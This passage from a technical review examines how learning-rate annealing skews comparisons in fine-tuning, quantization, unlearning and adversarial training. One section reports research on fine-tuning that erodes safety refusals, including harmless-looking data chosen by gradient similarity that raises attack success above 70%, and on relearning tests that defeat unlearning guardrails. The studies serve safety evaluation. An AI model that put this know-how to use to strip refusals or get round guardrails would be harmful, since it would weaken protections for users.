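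| 8B, pretraining only | +0.127 | −0.8 | **+1.1** |
| 1B, with midtraining | +0.062 | −0.1 | **+0.8** |
| 8B, with midtraining | +0.102 | −2.1 | **+1.1** |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | **+0.7** |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with midtraining | +0.055 | −0.3 | **+1.4** |

The model that never annealed did worse than the annealed model on both measures before fine-tuning, but better in all six settings afterwards. Some of the leads are small enough to be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all six.

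The midtraining runs provide the cleanest contrast. Yano and colleagues took a base model pretrained at a constant learning rate and trained two copies of it on the same new text, one at a constant rate and one with the rate falling to zero. The annealed copy had the lower loss each time, but after fine-tuning it scored 0.8 points lower at 1 billion parameters, 2.5 points lower at 8 billion, and 1.9 points lower in the 1-billion-parameter model with the longest training.

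Fine-tuning probably does some of the missing annealing. Its learning rate is usually well below the pretraining peak, so the noise sustained by the constant rate fades as the model learns to follow instructions. That would explain how the unannealed model catches up with the annealed one, and the unannealed model's lower sharpness could explain how it then does better. Across the seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper base models tended to score worse after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but so few schedules provide only weak support.

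The comparison may also favour the constant rate, because every schedule used the same peak learning rate of 0.0003 and annealed runs tend to do best at a higher peak than constant-rate runs. Watts and colleagues found that models pretrained at higher peaks forget less, so an annealed model pretrained at its own best peak might close the gap of about a point.

### Tuning the fine-tuning rate

Developers at Marin, an open project that trains language models, got what looks like the opposite result. Their 8-billion-parameter model did well on standard benchmarks but followed instructions badly after fine-tuning with a recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate a great deal solved much of the problem.

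To find the cause, Marin's *Experiment 950* pretrained three models of 1.4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One used a warmup-stable-decay schedule with a peak learning rate of 0.001, and the other two used cosine schedules with peaks of 0.001 and 0.0003. All three reached similar losses. The experiment then fine-tuned each model four times with a standard recipe. On an instruction-following test, the warmup-stable-decay model averaged 0.57, and the cosine models averaged 0.88 and 1.10, respectively. All three scores are close to the bottom of the scale, and the gap between the two models with a peak of 0.001 is less than two standard errors.

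Marin's explanation is that more time at a high learning rate produced larger weights, so a fine-tuning recipe designed for smaller weights changed the model's behaviour too little.

All three Marin schedules lowered the learning rate at the end, so the experiment does not compare annealed with unannealed models, but it does show that a fixed fine-tuning recipe can put a base model at a disadvantage because of its schedule. Yano and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning rate for each base model and found that more pretraining time at a high rate helped. The forgetting measurements by Rofin and colleagues have the opposite weakness to Marin's, because they used the same fine-tuning rates for every checkpoint, and a sharper checkpoint might have forgotten less at a lower rate.

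If a claim is about fine-tuned models, researchers should rank the arms after fine-tuning, with the fine-tuning learning rate tuned separately for each arm. Whether to anneal the base is then another setting to choose. Claims about the base model itself should still be tested on an annealed base, which may also be the better starting point for light fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one arm from an annealed checkpoint and another from an unannealed one is still unfair, because the two checkpoints differ in both loss and sharpness.

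### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. The rounding shifts the weights slightly, so a sharper model should degrade more. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues measured this degradation in hundreds of checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, the degradation stayed nearly level during the constant-rate phase, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell, even as the unquantized model's loss improved.

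Earlier scaling-law studies attributed the damage to the amount of training data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that these studies did not separate the effect of data from that of the learning-rate schedule, in one case because they scored checkpoints from different points in a run. Their own 160-million-parameter model supports this, since annealed branches trained on about 10 to 100 billion tokens all suffered similar damage. When they repeated an earlier set-up with cosine schedules, the damage grew with the token count as before. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

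Factors other than the final learning rate also matter. One cosine run suffered less damage than a warmup-stable-decay run even though its learning rate fell further for most of the annealing phase, perhaps because its peak rate had been much higher. Training length may matter too. Watts and colleagues found that 60-million-parameter models became more sensitive to quantization as training grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens, even with warmup-stable-decay. However, they annealed over the last 10% of each run, so longer runs also had longer annealing phases.

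Compression can also reverse a ranking. At full precision, annealed branches of the 160-million-parameter model beat averages of its constant-rate checkpoints. After quantization to 3 bits, the averages had a lower loss than every annealed branch. Averaging leaves the model in a flatter region of the loss landscape than annealing does. A team that plans to release a 3-bit model could therefore choose the wrong candidate if it ranks them at full precision.

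### Annealing without as much sharpness

Watts and colleagues tested three ways to try to keep the benefit of annealing while limiting the sharpness, using models of 20 to 150 million parameters: a higher peak learning rate, a shorter annealing phase, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low around the weights, but it roughly doubles the computation.

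All three reduced forgetting. In 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary training and by 0.1 after SAM, although both models learned the code equally well. SAM also did better when the base models had equal loss, so its benefit was not simply the effect of a shorter training run.

The team found that annealing over 20% of the run gave the base model the lowest loss, but annealing over 5%, the shortest length they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and forgetting other text. The 20% default suggested earlier may therefore be too long for a base model that will be heavily fine-tuned.

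SAM gave much of its benefit even when used only during annealing. The team took OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and annealed it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. The AdamW model scored slightly higher before fine-tuning, 43.2 against 42.9. But SAM reduced forgetting by 31% and 22% after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and by 35% after fine-tuning on general instructions, and it cut the damage from 4-bit quantization by 40%. It did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music text. Both models used the same annealing schedule, so this is good evidence that sharpness itself affects how much a model forgets, at least for some kinds of fine-tuning data.

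### Loss of refusals in ordinary fine-tuning

The abilities that a model can lose in fine-tuning include its refusals of harmful requests. This can happen even if the new data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports the effect of one pass over Alpaca, a set of general instructions, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a highly harmful answer to 0.3% of the test prompts. Afterwards the rates were:

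| Fine-tuning learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 roughly doubled the harm at every batch size, and the smallest batches caused the most harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that later studies have still mostly ignored the learning rate and the optimizer, and usually run each experiment once with fixed settings.

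Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that bad settings cause much of the problem. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on another harmless dataset, Dolly, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, with similar scores for general helpfulness. A lower rate could protect refusals just by teaching the model less, so they gave the slower runs more passes over the data. In one such comparison, unsafe answers still fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with no loss of helpfulness. (These figures count an answer as safe if it contains a standard refusal phrase, which is a crude test.)

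The most effective method tested was averaging the weights during fine-tuning, which reduced unsafe answers to about 3%. Averaging reduces noise, and because the average starts from the original weights, it also stays closer to them. An annealed run that ended equally far from the original model would show which of these effects protects the refusals.

The choice of fine-tuning data affects safety at least as much as the training settings do. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on a third harmless dataset, ORCA, and found that 0.0% of answers were unsafe with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, who picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks succeeded over 70% of the time after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

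The forgetting formula fits both findings. The learning rate and number of steps largely determine how far the weights move, while the data determines the direction and therefore the curvature along it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) similarly tracks how far the weights drift in dangerous directions during fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that the loss on harmful content keeps its shape after fine-tuning, which suggests that the model still has its safety behaviour, including refusals, in a less influential form.

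The measured harm from fine-tuning also depends on when researchers score the run. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models for five passes over each of several datasets. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally increased in the first two passes and then declined. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so most people would use that checkpoint, and a study that stopped after one pass would have overstated the harm.

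Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a measurement error that could easily be mistaken for a safety effect. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. They recommend choosing the fine-tuning settings for a specific capability goal and then comparing safety. This would also prevent a method from looking safe only because it had barely trained the model.

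### Do refusals survive better in an unannealed base?

None of these studies compares the loss of refusals in models built on annealed and unannealed bases. The sharpness results suggest that models built on an unannealed base would keep more refusals, but this may not hold. The studies of forgetting measured general abilities and loss on ordinary text, and refusals may depend on different directions in the weights. Developers also usually teach refusals after annealing, and that training changes the model's sensitivity again. In SmolLM3, for example, the damage from quantization fell during supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed.

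A direct test could start two branches from one checkpoint trained at a constant learning rate. One branch would anneal, while the other trained on the same text at the constant rate. Researchers would then give both the same safety training, tuning the learning rate for each, until they refused equally often. Finally, they would fine-tune both on harmless data at several learning rates and compare their refusal rates at equal scores on the new task.

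Equal refusal rates before the final stage would not show that the models will refuse at equal rates after it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* that models with the same loss after post-training can differ in how much they retain after further fine-tuning. The pairs of models that Yano and colleagues trained would be good ones to test first, since the models in each pair differ only in whether the learning rate fell.

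## Unlearning and resistance to relearning

Unlearning is training meant to rid a finished model of chosen knowledge or abilities, such as private details about a person or facts useful for making weapons. Researchers score the model on a forget set, which contains examples of what it should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Since unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, many researchers also run a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and measure how much of the lost knowledge comes back.

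An evaluation of resistance to relearning can involve three learning-rate schedules: the base model's, the unlearning run's and the relearning test's. A mismatch in any of them can make one unlearning method look better than another.

### The base model

Researchers usually measure the damage from unlearning by comparing the model's retained abilities before and after. If the base model is unannealed and the unlearning run lowers the learning rate to zero, the gain from annealing can hide the damage. A control run with the same schedule, trained only on the retain set, would reveal the hidden damage. Unlearning studies usually start from released chat models, which developers have normally annealed, so the problem mainly affects studies that start from pretraining checkpoints.

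Annealing the base could also change how much damage unlearning does, because it makes the model sharper. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, derive a lower limit on the cost of removing knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. Let γ be how far the score on the target knowledge has to fall, K the most that this score can change per unit of distance in the weights, μ the curvature of the score on retained knowledge, and ε the steepest slope of that score at the start. The weights have to move a distance of at least γ/K, so

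loss of retained knowledge ≥ μ·γ²/(2·K²) − ε·γ/K

If ε is negligible, tripling μ triples the minimum damage. But annealing may also raise K, because a sharper model could lose the target knowledge over a shorter distance. If K grew by 73%, the two effects would cancel. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether an annealed model is harder to unlearn. (It also assumes that moving the weights in any direction eventually harms retained knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.)

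For some benchmarks, researchers add the target knowledge to the model just before removing it. With TOFU, for example, they fine-tune a model on answers to questions about invented authors before they start unlearning. This knowledge is much easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Chew and colleagues applied one unlearning method, with identical settings, to real and invented faces and landmarks in two models that accept images and text. The models lost most of their knowledge of the invented faces and landmarks within the first epoch (one pass through the data), while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly. An unlearning run long enough for invented authors may therefore be too short for real people.

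In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) avoided this problem by training two models from scratch. Both are versions of CLIP, which matches images with captions, and both trained for 32 epochs on the same 400 million image–caption pairs with the same random seed. One also trained on 60,000 pairs that link invented people to private details such as phone numbers. Since the schedules match, the clean model is a good example of what unlearning should produce.

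### One learning rate for every method

Many benchmarks use the same learning rate for every unlearning method. Chew and colleagues tested how this affects a comparison of two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction. KL Min raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original ones. They scored each method by the model's performance on retained knowledge minus its performance on the knowledge to be forgotten, using examples held out from training.

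At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly won and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. The team used a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned eight methods for removing knowledge about ten public figures from a small language model. The learning rates they chose ranged from 0.0000012 to 0.000026, a factor of 22, so no single rate would have been fair to all eight methods.

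This may explain some odd results in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025), which used a learning rate of 0.00001 for all five of its baselines in one benchmark. On news articles, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, destroyed 99.7% of the model's measured knowledge of the retain set. SimNPO, a gentler method, barely changed the model's word-for-word recall of the forget set (21.14 against 21.15). Yüce and colleagues chose a rate about eight times lower for a method closely related to gradient ascent and one about twice as high for SimNPO. The shared rate was therefore probably too high for gradient ascent and too low for SimNPO, though the comparison is only suggestive because Yüce and colleagues used a different model and dataset.

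Tuning each method separately helps only if the search is wide enough. When Chew and colleagues tuned methods separately, GADiff, one of the oldest and simplest, came first on one model and second on the other. An earlier benchmark with shared settings had ranked a newer method, MANU, above it. However, Chew and colleagues tried only four learning rates per method and selected the highest in 11 of 16 cases. KL Min came third on LLaVA but seventh on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it removed almost nothing. The highest rate they tried for it on Qwen was 0.00002, well below the 0.00005 that had worked on LLaVA, so its poor ranking on Qwen may be a result of the search range.

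Yüce and colleagues also found that tuning improved the ranking of RMU, which an earlier paper had placed below several other methods on TOFU. After tuning, RMU scored 85.9 on a scale that subtracts damage to the model from the amount forgotten. Their own method scored 91.7, and a third scored 88.3 but badly harmed the model's general writing. They attribute RMU's improvement to the layer it acts on, the strength of its push and the learning rate, so the result is evidence for tuning in general rather than for tuning the learning rate alone. The final scores come from single runs.

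Their tuning procedure is a good model for other studies. For the public figures, they chose most settings using short runs of one epoch, but they wrote that such runs give "an unreliable signal" about the learning rate, so they chose the rate from full runs of five epochs on a cosine schedule. They trained all methods to the end of a schedule with a falling learning rate, so the ranking compares annealed endpoints.

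### When to stop

Other teams stop unlearning runs early or pick a checkpoint from the middle. Chew and colleagues trained for eight epochs and kept the one with the best score. In the comparison on news articles, Muhamed and colleagues planned to keep the last epoch before the model lost more than a tenth of its retained performance. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) stopped each run once accuracy on the forget set fell to chance.

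Stopping each run at a fixed level of forgetting prevents a method from looking harmless just because it has done very little. But it can mean comparing checkpoints from different points in the learning rate schedule. If the learning rate falls over a planned run, a method that causes forgetting quickly stops at a higher learning rate than a slower method, which leaves more noise in the weights. Researchers could avoid this by adjusting the length or strength of each run until every method reaches the same level of forgetting at the end of its schedule.

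The length of the run can change the ranking too. SALMUBench measures length in units of 30,468 image–caption pairs, the size of its forget set. Its leak score is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position the model gives the true private caption among 2,001 candidates, so lower is better. Before unlearning, the leak score was 0.236 and the model recognised 63.8% of ordinary test images. The target is the clean model's score of 0.001.

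| Method | Leak, 1 unit | Leak, 5 units | Leak, 20 units | Recognition, 1 unit | Recognition, 5 units | Recognition, 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic captions | 0.143 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 63.5% | 62.9% | 61.7% |
| Negative gradient | 0.179 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 63.8% | 63.0% | 58.7% |
| Direct similarity minimisation | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 63.8% | 61.5% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary training on retained pairs | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 64.6% | 63.8% | 63.7% |

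The generic-captions method retrains the model on the forget set's images with harmless captions. It was ahead of negative gradient (another name for gradient ascent) after one unit of training but far behind after five. Selvas-Sala and colleagues classify direct similarity minimisation, which pushes images and their private captions apart, as catastrophically damaging. That classification fits the method's results at five units and beyond, but at one unit forgetting was incomplete and there was no measurable harm to recognition.

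They also varied the learning rate for two of their nine methods, with the length fixed at five units. Generic captions did not reach the target at any learning rate, and higher rates only harmed recognition. Negative gradient could reach it, but only by weakening other image-caption links that it should have preserved, and recognition collapsed at high enough rates. The type of failure therefore did not depend on the learning rate for these two methods.

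This is compatible with the reversal Chew and colleagues found. Each method has its own trade-off between forgetting and damage, and the learning rate determines where on that trade-off a run ends. A shared rate can put one method at a good point and another at a bad one, and some methods have no good point. Selvas-Sala and colleagues call the failure types "robust properties of the methods", but that is too strong a conclusion from two methods at one length, especially since the failures in the table change with length.

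In the bottom row of the table, ordinary training on retained pairs, with no unlearning objective, removed nearly all of the leak within one unit. An unlearning method therefore needs a control given the same amount of further training on the same schedule. Otherwise, its developers may credit it with forgetting that further training alone would have caused. SALMUBench has no relearning test, so it is unclear whether ordinary training erased the private details or only hid them.

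A second control in the benchmark measures damage. Selvas-Sala and colleagues applied four of the methods to the clean model, which had nothing to forget. Its recognition score fell from 63.3% to between 60.6% and 62.9%, so at least part of the damage comes from the unlearning procedure itself.

### What a relearning test can show

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on sensitive biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. Further training on only five examples from the retain set brought accuracy back to 62.4%. Five examples can hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained after unlearning.

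Longer tests are harder to interpret because they can teach the model new things. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, and its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly. The model had no knowledge of the authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns that the questions share. In a relearning test on TOFU, the same improvement would have counted as recovered knowledge.

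The way to correct for this is to run the same test on a model that never had the knowledge:

knowledge recovered = unlearned model's score after the test − never-exposed model's score after the same test

If an unlearned model goes from 30% to 50%, and a never-exposed model reaches 42% after the same training, only 8 points of the 20-point rise count as recovery. The clean model in SALMUBench could serve as the never-exposed model, as could the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* for biology. It should have the same pretraining schedule as the base model, because a difference in annealing could affect how fast it learns.

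Feng and colleagues also found that the results depend on the format and the scoring rule. Models generally needed fewer examples to relearn when the test used the same format as the unlearning run, such as multiple-choice questions for both. After relearning, unlearned models regained the base model's accuracy when the team scored the letter of the chosen answer. They did not recover in the same way when the team scored the probability of each answer's text, especially after an unlearning method called NPO. Existing tests can therefore both overstate and understate how well unlearning has worked.

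Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of relearning data on models with 3 billion parameters. One was a tenth of the forget set, with the rest of the forget set held back for scoring. The other was 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to it. On Llama 3.2, RMU ranked fifth of seven methods with the first kind of data, when 53% of the forgotten answers came back, but second with the ordinary instructions, when 14% did. Gradient ascent was the worst with the first kind, at 68%, and fourth with the second, at 17%. (The scores seem to rest on few questions. Many are simple fractions, such as 68.42%, which is 13 out of 19. Gaps of a few points between methods therefore mean little.)

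### The test's length and learning rate

Work by Muhamed and colleagues illustrates why test length matters. They developed a guardrail that suppresses internal features linked to a hazardous subject when a prompt activates enough of them. It suits models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's service, where the company can keep the guardrail on.

In the relearning test, the team fine-tuned models on biology questions for ten epochs. With the guardrail on during fine-tuning, accuracy dropped to chance and stayed there for about six epochs, then gradually recovered. Keeping the guardrail on during testing as well extended the protection to the seventh epoch. A test that stopped after five epochs would have shown complete resistance to relearning.

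The test used only one learning rate, so it does not show whether the guardrail or that rate accounts for the six epochs. The models were also trained on the same questions used to score them, so the eventual rise in accuracy could be new learning. The RMU results suggest that it was, at least in part. After the same fine-tuning, the RMU model was more accurate than an ordinary model, which is hard to explain as the return of old knowledge alone.

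In the bowl model, the length and learning rate of a relearning test act together through S, the sum of the learning rates over all its steps. If relearning can restore at most c points in a direction with curvature h, the amount restored by the end of the test is

recovery = c·(1 − e^(−h·S))

Suppose one unlearned model can recover at most 20 points, with h = 0.1, and another can recover 50 points, with h = 0.01. In a short test with S = 10, they recover 12.6 and 4.8 points, so the second model looks more resistant. In a longer test with S = 100, they recover 20.0 and 31.6 points, so the first looks more resistant. Even when two tests have the same peak learning rate and number of steps, lowering the rate linearly to zero gives half the S of holding it constant.

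In the fine-tuning experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat described in the previous section, the learning rate had a large effect on the loss of refusals. It may affect the recovery of unlearned knowledge differently.

Testing at one fixed learning rate can also favor some unlearning methods over others. The methods change the weights in different ways, so the rate that brings back the most knowledge probably differs from model to model. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by testing each unlearned model at three learning rates and reporting the highest recovery at any point in the test. They ran each test three times and averaged the results.

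Using the worst rate for each model is right for a claim about worst-case resistance, but it tends to overstate recovery because the highest of several noisy readings is, on average, above the true value. With three independent readings whose standard deviation is 5 points, the average excess is 4.2 points. If another model's readings vary twice as much, its average excess is 8.5 points, and it will look less resistant even if it isn't. Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the worst rate for each model with one set of seeds and measuring recovery at that rate with another.

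### An effect of annealing itself

These studies show that the ranking of unlearning methods can depend on the learning rate and length of the unlearning run, and that apparent resistance to relearning can depend on the length and data of the relearning test. None of them varies annealing on its own, so any effect of annealing on these results is only inferred from what happens in pretraining and fine-tuning.

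The inference is plausible, though. If an unlearning run stops at a high learning rate, part of the rise in loss on the forget set may be noise. In the bowl model, further training at a much lower rate removes most of that noise, on any data that doesn't move the minimum. A relearning test at a low rate would also remove most of it, so forgotten knowledge would seem to return although the model had relearned nothing. Unlearning rates are usually far below those of pretraining, which should keep this noise small, but unlearning batches can be tiny (Chew and colleagues used two examples per batch), which makes the gradients noisier.

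Yang and colleagues have direct evidence for a different explanation of why knowledge returns. They estimated how much each neuron pushed the model towards or away from a forgotten answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. Most of the unlearning methods they tested had strengthened neurons that push against the answer more than they had weakened those that push towards it. Further training can then disrupt this suppression so that the model produces the answer again.

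To test this, they added a penalty on new suppression to a standard unlearning method. On Llama 3.2, recovery after training on a tenth of the forget set fell from 48% to 15%. The two methods share the same underlying loss, so this large difference suggests that suppression causes much of the recovery. Noise could still account for some of the rest.

A direct test would need little compute, since Yüce and colleagues ran each of their TOFU experiments on a single GPU. Researchers could unlearn at a constant learning rate, then continue from the result in two branches with the same unlearning objective and number of steps, keeping the rate constant in one and lowering it to zero in the other. They would then give both branches, and a model never exposed to the forgotten data, the same relearning tests at several learning rates and lengths. If the annealed branch starts with more of the forgotten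 knowledge but regains less during the test, noise was hiding part of that knowledge in the unannealed branch. Repeating the experiment with several unlearning methods would show whether annealing changes their ranking, and repeating it from annealed and unannealed copies of the base model would show whether the base model's schedule also matters.

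## Adversarial training: when the annealed endpoint misleads

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The usual advice to compare annealed endpoints is unreliable for image classifiers trained this way. Their robustness often peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines, so the fully annealed model can be much less robust than a checkpoint from the middle of the run.

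### The worst-case objective

An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the original images. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst altered version of each image:

minimise over θ: Σ_i max over δ of loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

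Here θ stands for the weights, x_i is an image, y_i is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The limit ε is usually 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the training program approximates it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random δ and repeats this step, typically ten times:

δ_new = clip(δ + a·sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image), −ε, ε)

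where a is a small step size and "clip" cuts any pixel change back to the limit. The program then takes a normal training step on the altered images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it with a weak attack overstates it, so many papers use AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The run lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the rest. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end. Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and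 they found it on four datasets:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last | Ordinary accuracy, best | Ordinary accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs. On the first three datasets, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly while robustness fell, so testing only on unaltered images would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet figures are less reliable because they come from further training of a released model and results varied a lot between epochs.

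The team also tried four smoother learning rate schedules on CIFAR-10, including cosine and linear decay. All of them led to robust overfitting, and none reached as high a peak in robust performance as the schedule with a sudden drop.

A shorter schedule can avoid the decline. In a form of adversarial training that saves compute by using a one-step attack, a 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell to zero finished at 46.8%, slightly above the 46.3% that a 200-epoch run reached at its best checkpoint. But the length had to be chosen carefully, because too few epochs gave a weaker model and too many brought the overfitting back.

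### Comparing one method's best with another's last

The decline makes a new kind of unfair comparison possible. If one paper reports method A's best checkpoint and another reports method B's last, then

A's best − B's last = (A's best − B's best) + (B's best − B's last)

The second bracket measures how much B overfits and has nothing to do with A.

TRADES, a well-known method that penalises the model when an attack changes its predictions, benefited from early stopping. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, 8 points above the last checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training, but their code stopped training one epoch after the learning rate dropped. Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary adversarial training early too, and it reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that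 early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from newer algorithms.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because their baseline also had a better weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 published methods. Training lasted between 30 and 300 epochs, weight decay varied by a factor of five, and only two methods used early stopping. In the paper's own runs, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 49.5% to 56.6%, a gain as large as many published improvements.

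Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005, while the developers of TRADES had used 0.0002. With those two settings, Pang and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 52.2% for ordinary adversarial training and 50.9% for TRADES. With 0.0005 for both, TRADES scored higher, at 53.8%. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) also stopped both methods early and used strong attacks, and TRADES led by 51.9% to 50.8%. So 1 or 2 points of the apparent 8-point gain seem to be real.

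The choice of checkpoint can still decide a comparison today. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained an 11-million-parameter network with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon. At the best checkpoints, SGD led by 45.8% to 43.9%. At the last checkpoints, Muon led by 43.7% to 41.7%. (They list one starting learning rate for this type of network, so separate tuning for each optimizer might change both results.)

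Both rankings are valid. The first matters to developers who will stop early, and the second shows which optimizer tolerates long training better. But a result from the last checkpoint is hard to interpret without the training schedule. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both checkpoints and ends training 10 epochs after the first drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues ended training 100 epochs after theirs, which gave overfitting far more time to develop.

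### Choosing the checkpoint on test data

Researchers introduce another bias if they choose the best checkpoint by its test score. As with the highest of several relearning results, the top score is partly luck. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p·(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.5 points for p = 50% and 10,000 test images. If 100 equally robust checkpoints had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller, because checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same images. It could still be large enough to create a half-point "improvement", especially for a method with more checkpoints to choose from.

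A validation set removes this bias. Researchers hold back some training images, choose the checkpoint by its robust accuracy on those, and score only that checkpoint on the test set. Selection still inflates the checkpoint's validation score, but not its test score, because the test images weren't used to choose it.

Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using a validation set of 1,000 held-out images. It scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the highest test score. The bias was evidently small in that run, and the small validation set was good enough despite a standard error of about 1.6 points.

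The attack used for validation needs to be strong as well. Gowal and colleagues trained one model with a method called MART, and it scored 71.1% against a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.6% against stronger ones. Choosing checkpoints with the weak attack could favour those that make gradients less useful to the attack without being more robust.

A validation set does not protect against years of tuning on the same benchmark. *SORA* (2026) raises this concern about adversarial training, and therefore also tests its method on datasets and architectures that earlier work had not used. It reports at least as much tuning time for many of the baselines as for its own method.

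### Which improvements hold at both checkpoints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, provide the most useful comparison of the proposed remedies. They trained each method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, chose the best checkpoint on a validation set, and also scored the last. These are robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Method | Small network, best | Small network, last | Large network, best | Large network, last |
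|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.5% | 42.3% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| TRADES | 48.1% | 46.4% | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% | 52.7% | 46.3% |
| Weight averaging with distillation | 49.8% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 50.1% | 49.9% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 54.8% |

Weight averaging, the substitute for annealing described earlier, helps at both checkpoints but does not stop the decline, because the older, more robust weights gradually count for less in the running average. Gowal and colleagues found that averaging added 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and kept robustness near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping time matters less. Combining averaging with distillation, which trains the model to match another model's predictions, prevents most of the decline.

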